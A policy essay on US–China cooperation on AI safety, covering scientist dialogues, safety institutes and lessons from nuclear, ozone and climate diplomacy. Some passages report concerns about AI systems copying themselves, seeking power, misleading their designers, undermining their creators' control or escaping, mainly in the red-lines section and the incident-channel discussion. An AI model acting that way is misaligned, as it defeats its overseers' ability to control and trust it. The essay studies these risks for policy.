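| Beijing, March 10–11, 2024 | Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI | Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton | Five red lines; registration of large training runs |
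| Venice, September 5–8, 2024 | Yao, Xue, Fu, Tang Jie of Zhipu AI | Bengio, Hinton, former Irish president Mary Robinson | Emergency plans; proof of safety before release; research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 22–25, 2025 | Yao, Xue, Fu, Wei Kai of a government institute | Bengio, Hinton, Sam Bowman of Anthropic | Safety tests before and after release; red lines that others can verify |
| London, April 17–19, 2026 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Bengio, Russell | Limits on AI's use in cyber and biological attacks |

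IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has the Beijing list. No AI system should:

1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
2. unduly increase its own power and influence;
3. substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
4. be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses;
5. be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

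The scientists also proposed ways to enforce these limits. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size, developers would have to show that their systems would stay within the limits, and countries would have to pass an international audit of their rules to keep access to global markets.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. A developer whose model passes a threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the system is safe. States would also fund research into ways to check each other's claims.

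Neither the United States nor China has written the red lines into law, and AI systems have moved closer to crossing them. Sixteen months after the Beijing meeting, the scientists meeting in Shanghai warned that some systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. At the London meeting, they wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

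Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤：防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the London statement in English and Chinese. The statement is mostly about criminals and terrorists, which two rival governments can discuss more easily because neither has to admit that it is a danger itself. The scientists expected people with few resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, and asked for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and a legal compact under which dangerous cyber abilities would trigger tests and a delayed release.

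### Seven years of Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since about 2019. Two American participants, former officials Ryan Hass and David Edelman, discussed them in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman said the talks let people explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". He added that serving officials do not have time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies.

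He hoped the talks gave governments better ideas than they would otherwise have, but neither he nor Hass named an official position that came from them. The talks may have led to the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons, which also concerned AI and national security, but a shared subject is weak evidence, and both governments had their own reasons to want the statement.

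Hass called the official Geneva talks of 2024 "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was about five years old by then and should have been able to help with that kind of problem. Hass says progress is "jagged", with several apparently useless meetings before a productive one. He may be right, but the claim is hard to disprove, and people who have put seven years into a dialogue have a motive to believe it.

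### A network of safety institutes without China

AI safety institutes have closer ties to governments. China was not invited to the leaders' session of the AI Seoul Summit, where Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024). They wanted a network of "key partners" that might share information about models, monitor incidents and create tests together.

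The network began work later that year. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety". UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya has joined since Seoul, and Germany and Italy are no longer listed separately from the EU.

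According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, foreign AI policy contacts told Chinese experts in 2024 that China would need its own safety institute even to be considered for an invitation to the network. The experts pressed their government to set one up, and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025 after months of bureaucratic competition. China was still not a member of the network in July 2026.

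Chinese researchers are excluded from the network but can still read its published work. The network's first guide to good practice, completed in July 2026, is public and explains how to choose tests, compare results and draw out a model's best performance. Chinese evaluators miss the discussions behind the guide and the chance to shape the next one. The US institute, by contrast, can use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests", according to NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the institute.

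Some members deal with Chinese organisations separately. Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on testing models for weaknesses, and Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's institute, signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing and Venice. In July 2026 CnAISDA held a closed meeting in Shanghai for more than 70 people. They included members of British, American, Singaporean and South Korean conference delegations, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), which does not specify whether any of them worked for a safety institute.

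### Can China's association test models or speak for the state?

CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing organisations, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the government research institute where Wei Kai works. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found no sign that CnAISDA tested models itself or had its own staff or budget. The British institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its name put "safety" first in English but "development" first in Chinese. Singer and colleagues concluded that its main job was to represent China abroad.

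Several of CnAISDA's members test models. In July 2025 CAICT published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, rating two as high risk and nine as medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Most of CAICT's reported results don't name the model, which makes them less useful to foreign evaluators. At the Shanghai meeting in 2026, Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated testing. CnAISDA can therefore bring together people who know how to test models, but there is no sign that it can order a company to submit a model.

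CnAISDA's authority to speak for China is also limited. It says it represents China in exchanges with foreign safety institutes, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote that the government had supported its creation. Sheehan heard that it came under the National Development and Reform Commission, although it isn't formally part of the government. A foreign institute could reasonably use it to arrange a workshop, but for talks about mandatory testing, Sheehan recommends the Cyberspace Administration.

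The American side has a similar problem, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls an "expertise-authority gap". The US institute knows more about testing frontier models than most of the government, but companies submit their models voluntarily and the institute can't stop a release. Even if China joined the network, many participants would still have to persuade decision-makers at home.

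CnAISDA provides the clearest sign that IDAIS ideas have spread. The proposal it presented at its launch in Paris called for red lines, early-warning thresholds and the means to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". A year earlier, the scientists in Beijing had wanted governments to be able to "stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Yao, Xue and Fu were involved in both efforts and probably brought the ideas from IDAIS to CnAISDA, but CnAISDA doesn't write China's rules.

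There is some evidence that China's leaders are concerned. The official account of a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 contains a warning of "unprecedented risks" and a call for risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think the people behind CnAISDA may have influenced Xi. However, Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the session, did not sign any of the first four IDAIS statements. He later warned publicly about losing control of AI that improves itself, according to AI Safety China's *Special Edition*. The leadership could have learned of the danger from him without an international dialogue.

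### Chinese scientists and the International AI Safety Report

The expert report planned at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report. According to Singer and colleagues, three leading Chinese scientists helped oversee the 2025 edition. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the advisory panel, and Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes safety discussions, helped write the report.

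According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the 2026 edition, but the experts had full discretion over the content. Chinese involvement makes it harder for Beijing to dismiss the evidence as a Western invention, but it doesn't oblige Beijing to act on that evidence, and neither does involvement in the UN's separate scientific panel.

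### What can be traced to Pugwash?

The best-known precedent is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957. The organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with one of its founders, Joseph Rotblat. Its supporters credit it with helping to bring about several treaties, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Treaty | Pugwash contribution | Evidence of influence |
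|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | A joint proposal for sealed automatic stations to detect underground tests | Strong for the proposal, weak for the treaty |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | American arguments to Soviet scientists that missile defences would feed the arms race | Moderate |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Workshops on inspecting chemical plants, attended by diplomats as well as scientists | Moderate |

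American and Soviet scientists proposed the sealed stations, known as "black boxes", at an unofficial Pugwash conference in London in September 1962. By December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered to host three. The two governments then failed to agree on how many inspections to allow, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left underground tests legal, so it didn't need the stations.

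The missile defence case took much longer. Two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, argued against such defences at a Pugwash conference in India in 1964. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still defending them when he met President Lyndon Johnson in 1967, but Moscow agreed to limit them in 1972. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) argues that scientists' contacts helped change Soviet minds. But by 1967 American officials were also making the argument directly to the Soviets, and the defences were expensive and did not work well. Pugwash probably helped, but nobody can say whether the treaty would have failed without it.

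No government is known to have made an offer like Khrushchev's in response to an IDAIS statement. The dialogues are only three years old, less than half the eight years between the 1964 conference and the missile treaty, but there may be less time to persuade governments about AI. Such contacts can also lapse easily, as they did at Pugwash, where Chinese scientists attended the first conference but stayed away from the early 1960s until the mid-1980s.

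### Are the Chinese participants independent?

Chinese participants in these talks are less independent of the state than Western professors usually are. Singer and colleagues note that Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials and that universities align their research priorities with national goals. A Chinese professor who publicly contradicts Beijing on a sensitive subject takes a much bigger risk than an American who criticises Trump. A Chinese signature on a statement may therefore mean only that the authorities found the statement acceptable.

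Soviet scientists at Pugwash were not independent either, and they were useful partly because their connections let them take ideas to the Kremlin. The same applies to Fu Ying, and to Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council. A well-connected professor is better than an independent one for getting an American's idea to Chinese leaders, though neither is likely to be much help to an American who wants an honest account of China's military AI.

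Chinese signatories have also gone beyond their government's usual positions. The Beijing statement would make access to global markets depend on an international audit, which fits poorly with China's emphasis on each country's sovereignty over AI. In London, Yao and Zhang supported delaying the release of some powerful models. The statement calls this particularly important for open-weight models, which Chinese officials promote abroad. Fu has argued that open models make problems easier to detect, directly challenging Bengio. So the Chinese participants do not all take the same position, at least on technical questions.

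Another objection is that the meetings create an appearance of progress, since governments can welcome a statement and change nothing. Edelman replies that "no one wants to have a conversation for its own sake", but good intentions don't answer the objection. It would help if organisers published, with each new statement, what governments and companies had done about the previous one. At the first dialogue, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the scientists called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They repeated the request in Beijing five months later.

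## What nuclear arms control shows

China has been deciding whether to join nuclear agreements for more than sixty years, and that history shows what made it change its mind. It rejected the first test ban when it did not yet have a bomb. It waited 24 years to join the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and it signed a ban on all nuclear tests eight weeks after its last declared explosion.

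### From refusal in 1963 to a signature in 1996

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Beijing called it a fraud and proposed a world conference to abolish nuclear weapons. The three signatories had tens of thousands of warheads between them and China had none, so the treaty would have restricted China far more than them. The treaty was also partly meant to slow China down. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, had instructions to explore with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, how to stop the Chinese programme. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and never joined the treaty, although it stopped testing in the atmosphere after 1980.

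The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 would have constrained China much less. It recognises China as one of five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested by the end of 1966. China could have joined without giving up any warheads, but it objected to the treaty as a superpower monopoly and stayed out until March 1992.

By 1991, China's circumstances had changed more than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had. The government wanted to end its isolation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. France, the only other recognised nuclear state outside the treaty, announced in June 1991 that it would join, and China said the same two months later. Staying out no longer brought any military benefit, and it would have left China as the only recognised nuclear state outside the treaty.

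China helped negotiate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from the start. It gave up its demand for an exemption for "peaceful" explosions, such as those for digging canals, and in return won a higher threshold for approving inspections. The chairman's draft required a simple majority of a 51-member council, but after China objected, the final text required 30 votes. China signed on September 24, 1996, the day the treaty opened for signature. It had stopped testing only after a last series of tests, which ended on July 29, gave it the data it wanted.

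China has signed the nuclear test ban treaty but still has not ratified it. Neither has the United States, whose Senate voted it down in 1999. The treaty cannot enter into force until both countries ratify it, and on-site inspections can begin only after that. This suits Beijing fairly well, because it gets credit for signing without having to accept inspectors.

The Missile Technology Control Regime is the only case here in which China applied to join and was not admitted. This informal group restricts exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. China promised in the early 1990s to follow its guidelines in exchange for relief from American sanctions. It published its own missile export rules in 2002 and applied for membership in 2004, but the members, who decide by consensus, could not agree. American officials doubted that Beijing controlled its exporters,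 since Chinese companies were still selling missile technology abroad. A similar group for nuclear exports admitted China in 2004.

The doubts were reasonable, and membership would have given China a veto over the group's decisions and access to members' information about smuggling. But the refusal left China free to interpret its own promises. The Chinese experts who pushed for an AI safety institute were similarly disappointed by the international network.

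### The empty chairs in Vienna

On June 22, 2020, American and Russian officials met in Vienna to discuss what should follow New START, the treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The Trump administration wanted the next agreement to include China. Before the meeting, the American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, posted a photograph of the table with small Chinese flags in front of empty chairs and called China a "no-show".

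China had already publicly declined the invitation more than once, so the photograph made a known refusal look like a failure to turn up. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, called it an "odd scene" and complained that the Americans had displayed China's flag without its consent. Fu later spoke for China at the Security Council's AI briefing in September 2026.

The stunt probably did some harm, because it gave Beijing a grievance to talk about instead of its arsenal and no added reason to attend. Three years later, Britain would not confirm that a Chinese vice minister had attended the second day of the Bletchley Park summit. In both cases the host was thinking about how China's absence or presence would look to its own side.

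### Should a smaller arsenal accept the same limits?

China mainly argues that the two countries with the most warheads should cut their arsenals first. In July 2020 Fu said China would join the talks the next day if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. The offer carried no risk for him, because no American president was going to accept it. The argument that the largest arsenals should be cut first is more serious than that offer, and warhead numbers have changed since 2020.

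| Warheads in military stockpiles | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 320 | 3,800 | 4,315 |
| January 2025 | 600 | 3,700 | 4,309 |

These estimates, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, leave out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. China publishes no figures. The American stockpile was about twelve times the size of China's in 2020 and about six times in 2025.

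American officials reply that the growth of China's arsenal matters more than its current size. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The officials also say that a government that hides its numbers forces others to plan for the worst. They add that the United States has to deter Russia and China at the same time, so a limit agreed with Moscow alone leaves out part of the threat.

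The strength of China's argument depends on the kind of limit proposed. The argument is weak against an equal ceiling at the New START level, which would have required no cuts from China and let it more than double its arsenal. It is much stronger against a freeze at present numbers, which would make the American lead permanent, and against inspections. A country with a few hundred warheads relies partly on its rival not knowing where they all are. If American planners knew where China's were, they might hope to destroy most of them in a first strike. The United States can reveal far more about its own arsenal before facing the same risk.

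American officials have for years asked China to discuss measures on accidents, warnings and launch notices, and China has mostly refused. The reasons above don't explain these refusals, because such measures don't affect how many warheads anyone has.

### Suspended over Taiwan

Chinese and American officials held their first nuclear arms control talks in about five years on November 6, 2023, four days after the Bletchley summit ended. Sun Xiaobo, Fu's successor at the foreign ministry, met Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, in Washington. The Americans asked for more openness about the Chinese build-up and for practical steps to reduce risks. The two sides did not hold a second round, and in July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry said it was holding off because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

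U.S. arms sales to Taiwan don't fully explain China's decision to suspend the talks. The United States had been arming Taiwan for decades, including in the months before the 2023 meeting. China also kept other channels open. Xi and Joe Biden made their Lima statement on nuclear weapons four months after the suspension. After the Trump administration approved more than $10 billion in arms for Taiwan in December 2025, Chinese and American officials still met quietly in 2026 on the sidelines of multilateral gatherings, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

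A more likely explanation is that the United States wanted the talks more than China did. Beijing wanted little from a second round, so it could punish Washington by suspending the talks without giving up much. If so, China would be more likely to suspend the AI dialogue if the agenda shrank to American requests and left out what China wants, such as information about American cyber tools.

### Since New START expired

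New START expired in February 2026, leaving the American and Russian arsenals without treaty limits. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, and inspections had already stopped. Trump has called for three-way talks with Russia and China.

The quiet US talks with China in 2026 concerned Washington's accusation that China carried out a nuclear explosion of about ten tons in June 2020, which would break the test ban. (American officials have given the date as June 22, the day China's seats were empty at the arms control talks.) Ten tons is less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and the treaty's monitoring network was designed to detect explosions of around a thousand tons. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pushing for each side to visit the other's sites. It also reported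 that China had proposed mutual visits to weapons laboratories, which senior Chinese officials denied, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

Two days after those reports of possible visits, a senior State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, repeated the accusation at a public event in New York that several diplomats found "confrontational". He argued that the treaty's system could not verify a ban that covers even the smallest tests. He may be right, but a public attack is a poor way to prepare for visits that might help with verification.

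On November 19 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a four-point declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the last point they repeat that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no date for the dialogue and don't mention cutting arsenals, which China has consistently refused to discuss in a three-way format, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted.

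Two small signs suggest that China's position may be shifting. Xi's statement before the meeting left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China would take part. Trump also told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether he would cut his arsenal by 2,000 weapons if they stopped building, which would leave the United States with about 1,700, still nearly three times China's 600. If Trump's account is accurate, Beijing has moved from demanding equality to proposing specific terms. But he was giving his version of a private conversation, and an omission from one statement is weak evidence of a new policy.

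China did accept talks about risk in Shenzhen, and a similar measure, the AI incident channel, in September. Neither sets a numerical limit on anything China is building.

### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have had a telephone link between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but getting someone to answer has been difficult.

In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who could discuss the collision, and China held the crew for eleven days. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, Biden's chief Asia adviser, complained that the hotline to China had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese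 balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The Chinese ministry declined, and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

Part of the reason is that a Chinese officer who takes an American call during a crisis has to say something, possibly before anyone below the top leadership knows China's position. It's safer not to answer. Some Chinese officials also dislike the whole idea of crisis communication, because they think improving it makes it safer for American ships and planes to operate near China, and they want those operations to stop.

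Officials have taken calls when they wanted the information. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called to say that none was coming, and his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, answered. In September 2024 China notified the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific.

The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, offers a better model. It carried text, so each side had time to translate and think. Operators on both sides sent test messages every hour, so someone was always at the line. During the Middle East war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. The United States sent aircraft to help and used the line to tell Moscow why, before Soviet commanders could draw their own conclusions.

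An AI incident channel would similarly need a desk staffed at all hours, written messages, frequent tests, and an agreed rule that acknowledging a warning concedes nothing. The duty officer would have to be able to accept a message without first asking a vice premier. Such a channel may get better results than the calls in 2001 and 2023, when the caller wanted something from a government that felt wronged. A warning about an escaped AI agent would give the recipient information it badly needs, as Milley's call did. Getting the sender to admit a mistake would still be the harder part.

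### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Two days after the Shenzhen summit, governments meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start developing international rules on weapons that can choose and attack targets without human control. The convention's 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Most governments wanted a stronger outcome than the conference produced. On October 29, 163 states had voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The conference began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, under the draft, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included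 "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the work will run for two more years, with no commitment to binding rules.

Russia was the main obstacle in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, but the United States was also reluctant, as was Israel according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). China took the other side, at least in its statements. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, lists China with the European states, Ukraine and Iran among those that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. "Willingness" is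 vague, and the summary doesn't quote a Chinese delegate.

Chinese state media had readily drawn the contrast. In September, Xinhua relayed a Washington Post account of how American and Russian diplomats had cut safeguards from an earlier draft. The diplomats removed requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable, and that a human review the targets an AI system picks. Each delegation brought about ten lawyers. Xinhua did not report China's view of the deleted passages.

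China could support a protocol with little risk that one would be adopted, because Russia was certain to object. China has also defined the weapons it would ban very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the same convention, it listed five features of an unacceptable weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it starts and that it can develop beyond what its makers expected. Few generals would want such a weapon, so banning it would leave most military AI unrestricted.

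China's position may still be sincere. Nine months earlier, China had declined to endorse the voluntary text on military AI at the REAIM summit in A Coruña, but here it was more open to a binding one, which fits its stated preference for the UN. A government could test how serious China is by offering a protocol with a wider definition and seeing whether China is still willing.

### What carries over to AI

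The timing of China's decisions seems the most useful part of the nuclear history. China refused the 1963 test ban, which would have stopped it from catching up, and signed later agreements, including the 1996 test ban, once they protected a position it had already reached. As long as Chinese companies trail, Beijing would see a proposal to halt the training of larger AI models much as it saw the 1963 ban. It might see the same proposal more like the 1996 ban once they had caught up. Until then, rules that don't affect which country is ahead, such as incident reporting, have a better chance of being accepted.

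China's role in drafting also mattered. It negotiated the test ban's inspection rules for more than two years, then signed on the first day. It had no comparable role in the 1963 treaty. One success is weak evidence, and China won terms that made inspections harder, so a host that lets China help draft an agreement should expect to make concessions.

Methods for verifying nuclear arms agreements don't work well for AI. Even warheads, which are physical objects, are hard to count without cooperation. In 2021 American researchers used commercial satellite images to find about 300 new missile silos in the Chinese desert, but such images don't show how many of the silos hold missiles. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, addressed this problem by allowing up to 18 inspections a year. Satellites can also spot a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training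 a dangerous model or recommending videos, and an engineer can copy a finished model in minutes. Chips are the closest equivalent to silos, so AI inspectors would do better to start with them.

Another difference is that private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments owned the nuclear weapons. A president who signed an arms limit could order the armed forces to respect it, but neither Trump nor Xi could keep a promise about AI models without domestic rules that bind those companies. However, the companies have commercial reasons to prevent accidents, which missile forces did not have.

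China's argument that it should be left out of nuclear arms control until the United States cuts its larger arsenal applies only partly to AI. The American lead in AI computing power is about five to one, close to the six-to-one lead in warheads, so Chinese diplomats could use almost the same argument against equal cuts in computing power. The argument would be less plausible for the models themselves, because China is only months behind and could cause nearly the same accidents as the United States.

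## What ozone and climate talks show

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but every country emits greenhouse gases, and in the 1980s most used the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Ozone and climate negotiators had to persuade China to bear costs it could have left to other countries. No world government exists to make a state join a treaty or keep its promises. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled which agreements countries would join and keep without being forced to, and found that these achieve little when many countries share the problem.

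### A treaty that has to enforce itself

A simple version of Barrett's model has ten equal states. When a state acts against a shared danger, it loses 10 units, and every state, including itself, gains 3. A state that acts alone therefore has a net loss of 7, so no state acts, although each would have a net gain of 20 if all ten did.

Now let some of the states form a group whose members act whenever that leaves them better off than if none of them did.

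| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, because acting would lose them 1 each and they don't | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 |
| 10 | 20 | no outsiders |

The stable group has four members. If one leaves, the other three would lose by acting, so they would stop, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 2 to 0. A fifth state would get 5 by joining, but it gets 12 by staying out while the four continue to act. The ten states together get 80, compared with 200 if they all acted.

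A penalty on outsiders can keep all ten states in. The last state would earn 27 outside, so a penalty of 7 reduces that to the 20 it earns as a member. The same penalty is enough for any group of four or more, because a new member always gives up 10 and gets 3 back. A reward can also keep all ten in. If the four founders paid the other six states 7 each to join, each founder would give up 10.5 and be left with 9.5, far more than the 2 it earns when only the founders are members. But each founder would prefer that the other three paid.

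The example assumes that states are identical, can see who is acting and don't mind how much a rival gains. It also assumes that members can impose the penalty without hurting themselves, whereas real trade sanctions hurt both sides. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) points out that the consensus about small groups rests on particular numerical examples. *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* (Harstad) describes a model in which large groups can last. Its members agree on emissions but leave investment in green technology to each country. If one drops out, the rest sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to return, and short agreements discourage investment. This also hurts the country that left, so members have a reason to stay.

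### Ozone: trade limits and a fund

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 penalized countries that stayed out, and three years later its members added a reward for joining. Members agreed to cut CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. They also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty so that factories could not avoid the cuts by moving there, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. An annex to the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, as later amended, lists products containing the chemicals. A country outside the treaty therefore also had to worry about restrictions on its refrigerator exports.

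China stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first because it wanted many more families to own refrigerators, and using CFCs was the cheap way to make them. Developing countries that joined had ten extra years to comply, but China and India also wanted help to pay for substitutes.

In London in June 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to set up a fund with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if further countries joined. Britain offered at least $9 million, or $15 million if other major consumers joined, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. The fund began work on January 1, 1991, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. China joined the protocol in June 1991, and India joined a year later.

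The timing suggests that the money persuaded China to join, since the treaty had included trade limits since 1987 and China had stayed out. But those limits were still taking effect in stages, and they made waiting more expensive each year. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) credits the protocol's success partly to credible sanctions. Members had reason to apply them because companies that had given up CFCs did not want to compete with imports from companies that hadn't.

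At least some Chinese factories later broke the rules. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and in 2019 others traced much of the rise to eastern China. The government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Outsiders could detect the breach from air samples taken in South Korea and Japan, without sending inspectors to China.

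### Different duties, and 95 senators

Climate negotiators also gave rich and poor countries different duties, but without the time limit. In a 1992 framework convention, governments accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities". Rich countries would go first because they had caused most of the problem and could better afford to fix it. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol made this a strict division. Harstad counts 35 countries that committed to cutting emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels in the first period, and China was not one of them.

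Todd Stern, who worked on Kyoto in the Clinton White House and later led Obama's climate diplomacy, calls this division a "firewall". In the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast's *Todd Stern* (2019), he said Kyoto had no provision for the more advanced developing countries to take on commitments later. By about 2006 China was the world's largest emitter and still had no emissions limit under it.

On July 25, 1997, before the Kyoto talks began, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against signing any climate agreement that bound rich countries without scheduled commitments for developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy (Voteview, *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*, 1997). The Kyoto treaty did not yet exist, and Bill Clinton never submitted it to the Senate. But ratification would have needed two-thirds of the Senate, and George W. Bush cited the 95–0 vote when he rejected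 the treaty.

In 1988 the Senate had unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, which, like Kyoto, was easier on developing countries. Senators may have accepted this because the exemption for those countries was limited to ten years. Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, puts more weight on self-interest, since protecting the ozone layer looked like a bargain for the United States and Kyoto did not. Two treaties are too few to show which explanation matters more. Stern thought many senators would have opposed any climate agreement, but that Kyoto's exemption for China made the treaty hard even for supporters to defend.

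### Copenhagen: why did the premier stay away?

In December 2009, governments met in Copenhagen hoping to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. With a day left they had no short text for their leaders to consider, so late on Thursday, December 17, the Danish hosts gathered the leaders of about 25 countries to work on one. Premier Wen Jiabao was in the city but sent a vice foreign minister, He Yafei, in his place.

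On Friday afternoon He Yafei was still sitting opposite Barack Obama. Rapp, Schwägerl and Traufetter, writing in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, reconstructed an hour and a half of that meeting from accidental sound recordings. He Yafei rejected a global target of halving emissions by 2050 and kept asking for breaks to consult Wen. Obama said he respected the Chinese representative, but that "there is a premier here who is making a series of political decisions". He Yafei answered that he was speaking "on behalf of China".

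China says nobody invited Wen to the leaders' meeting. Xinhua's *Premier Wen at Copenhagen conference* (2009) reports that a foreign leader mentioned the meeting to him by chance at the Danish queen's dinner on Thursday. That leader's list of participants included China, but the Chinese delegation had received no notice. Wen sent He Yafei to protest. Wen repeated this account at a news conference the following March.

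Mark Lynas, a British journalist with the Maldives delegation, saw China's choice of delegate as a deliberate insult. In an article that the Taipei Times (2009) reprinted, he wrote that China blocked the talks and arranged for the West to take the blame, while the world's leaders waited for its delegate to telephone his "superiors". Cao's *When China said "no"* summarises other Western reports, which said that Wen was unhappy with American demands for outside checks on China's emissions. Brookings' *Climate Change and China's Global Responsibilities* called the choice of delegate a "clumsy tactic" of a kind Beijing was usually too smart to use.

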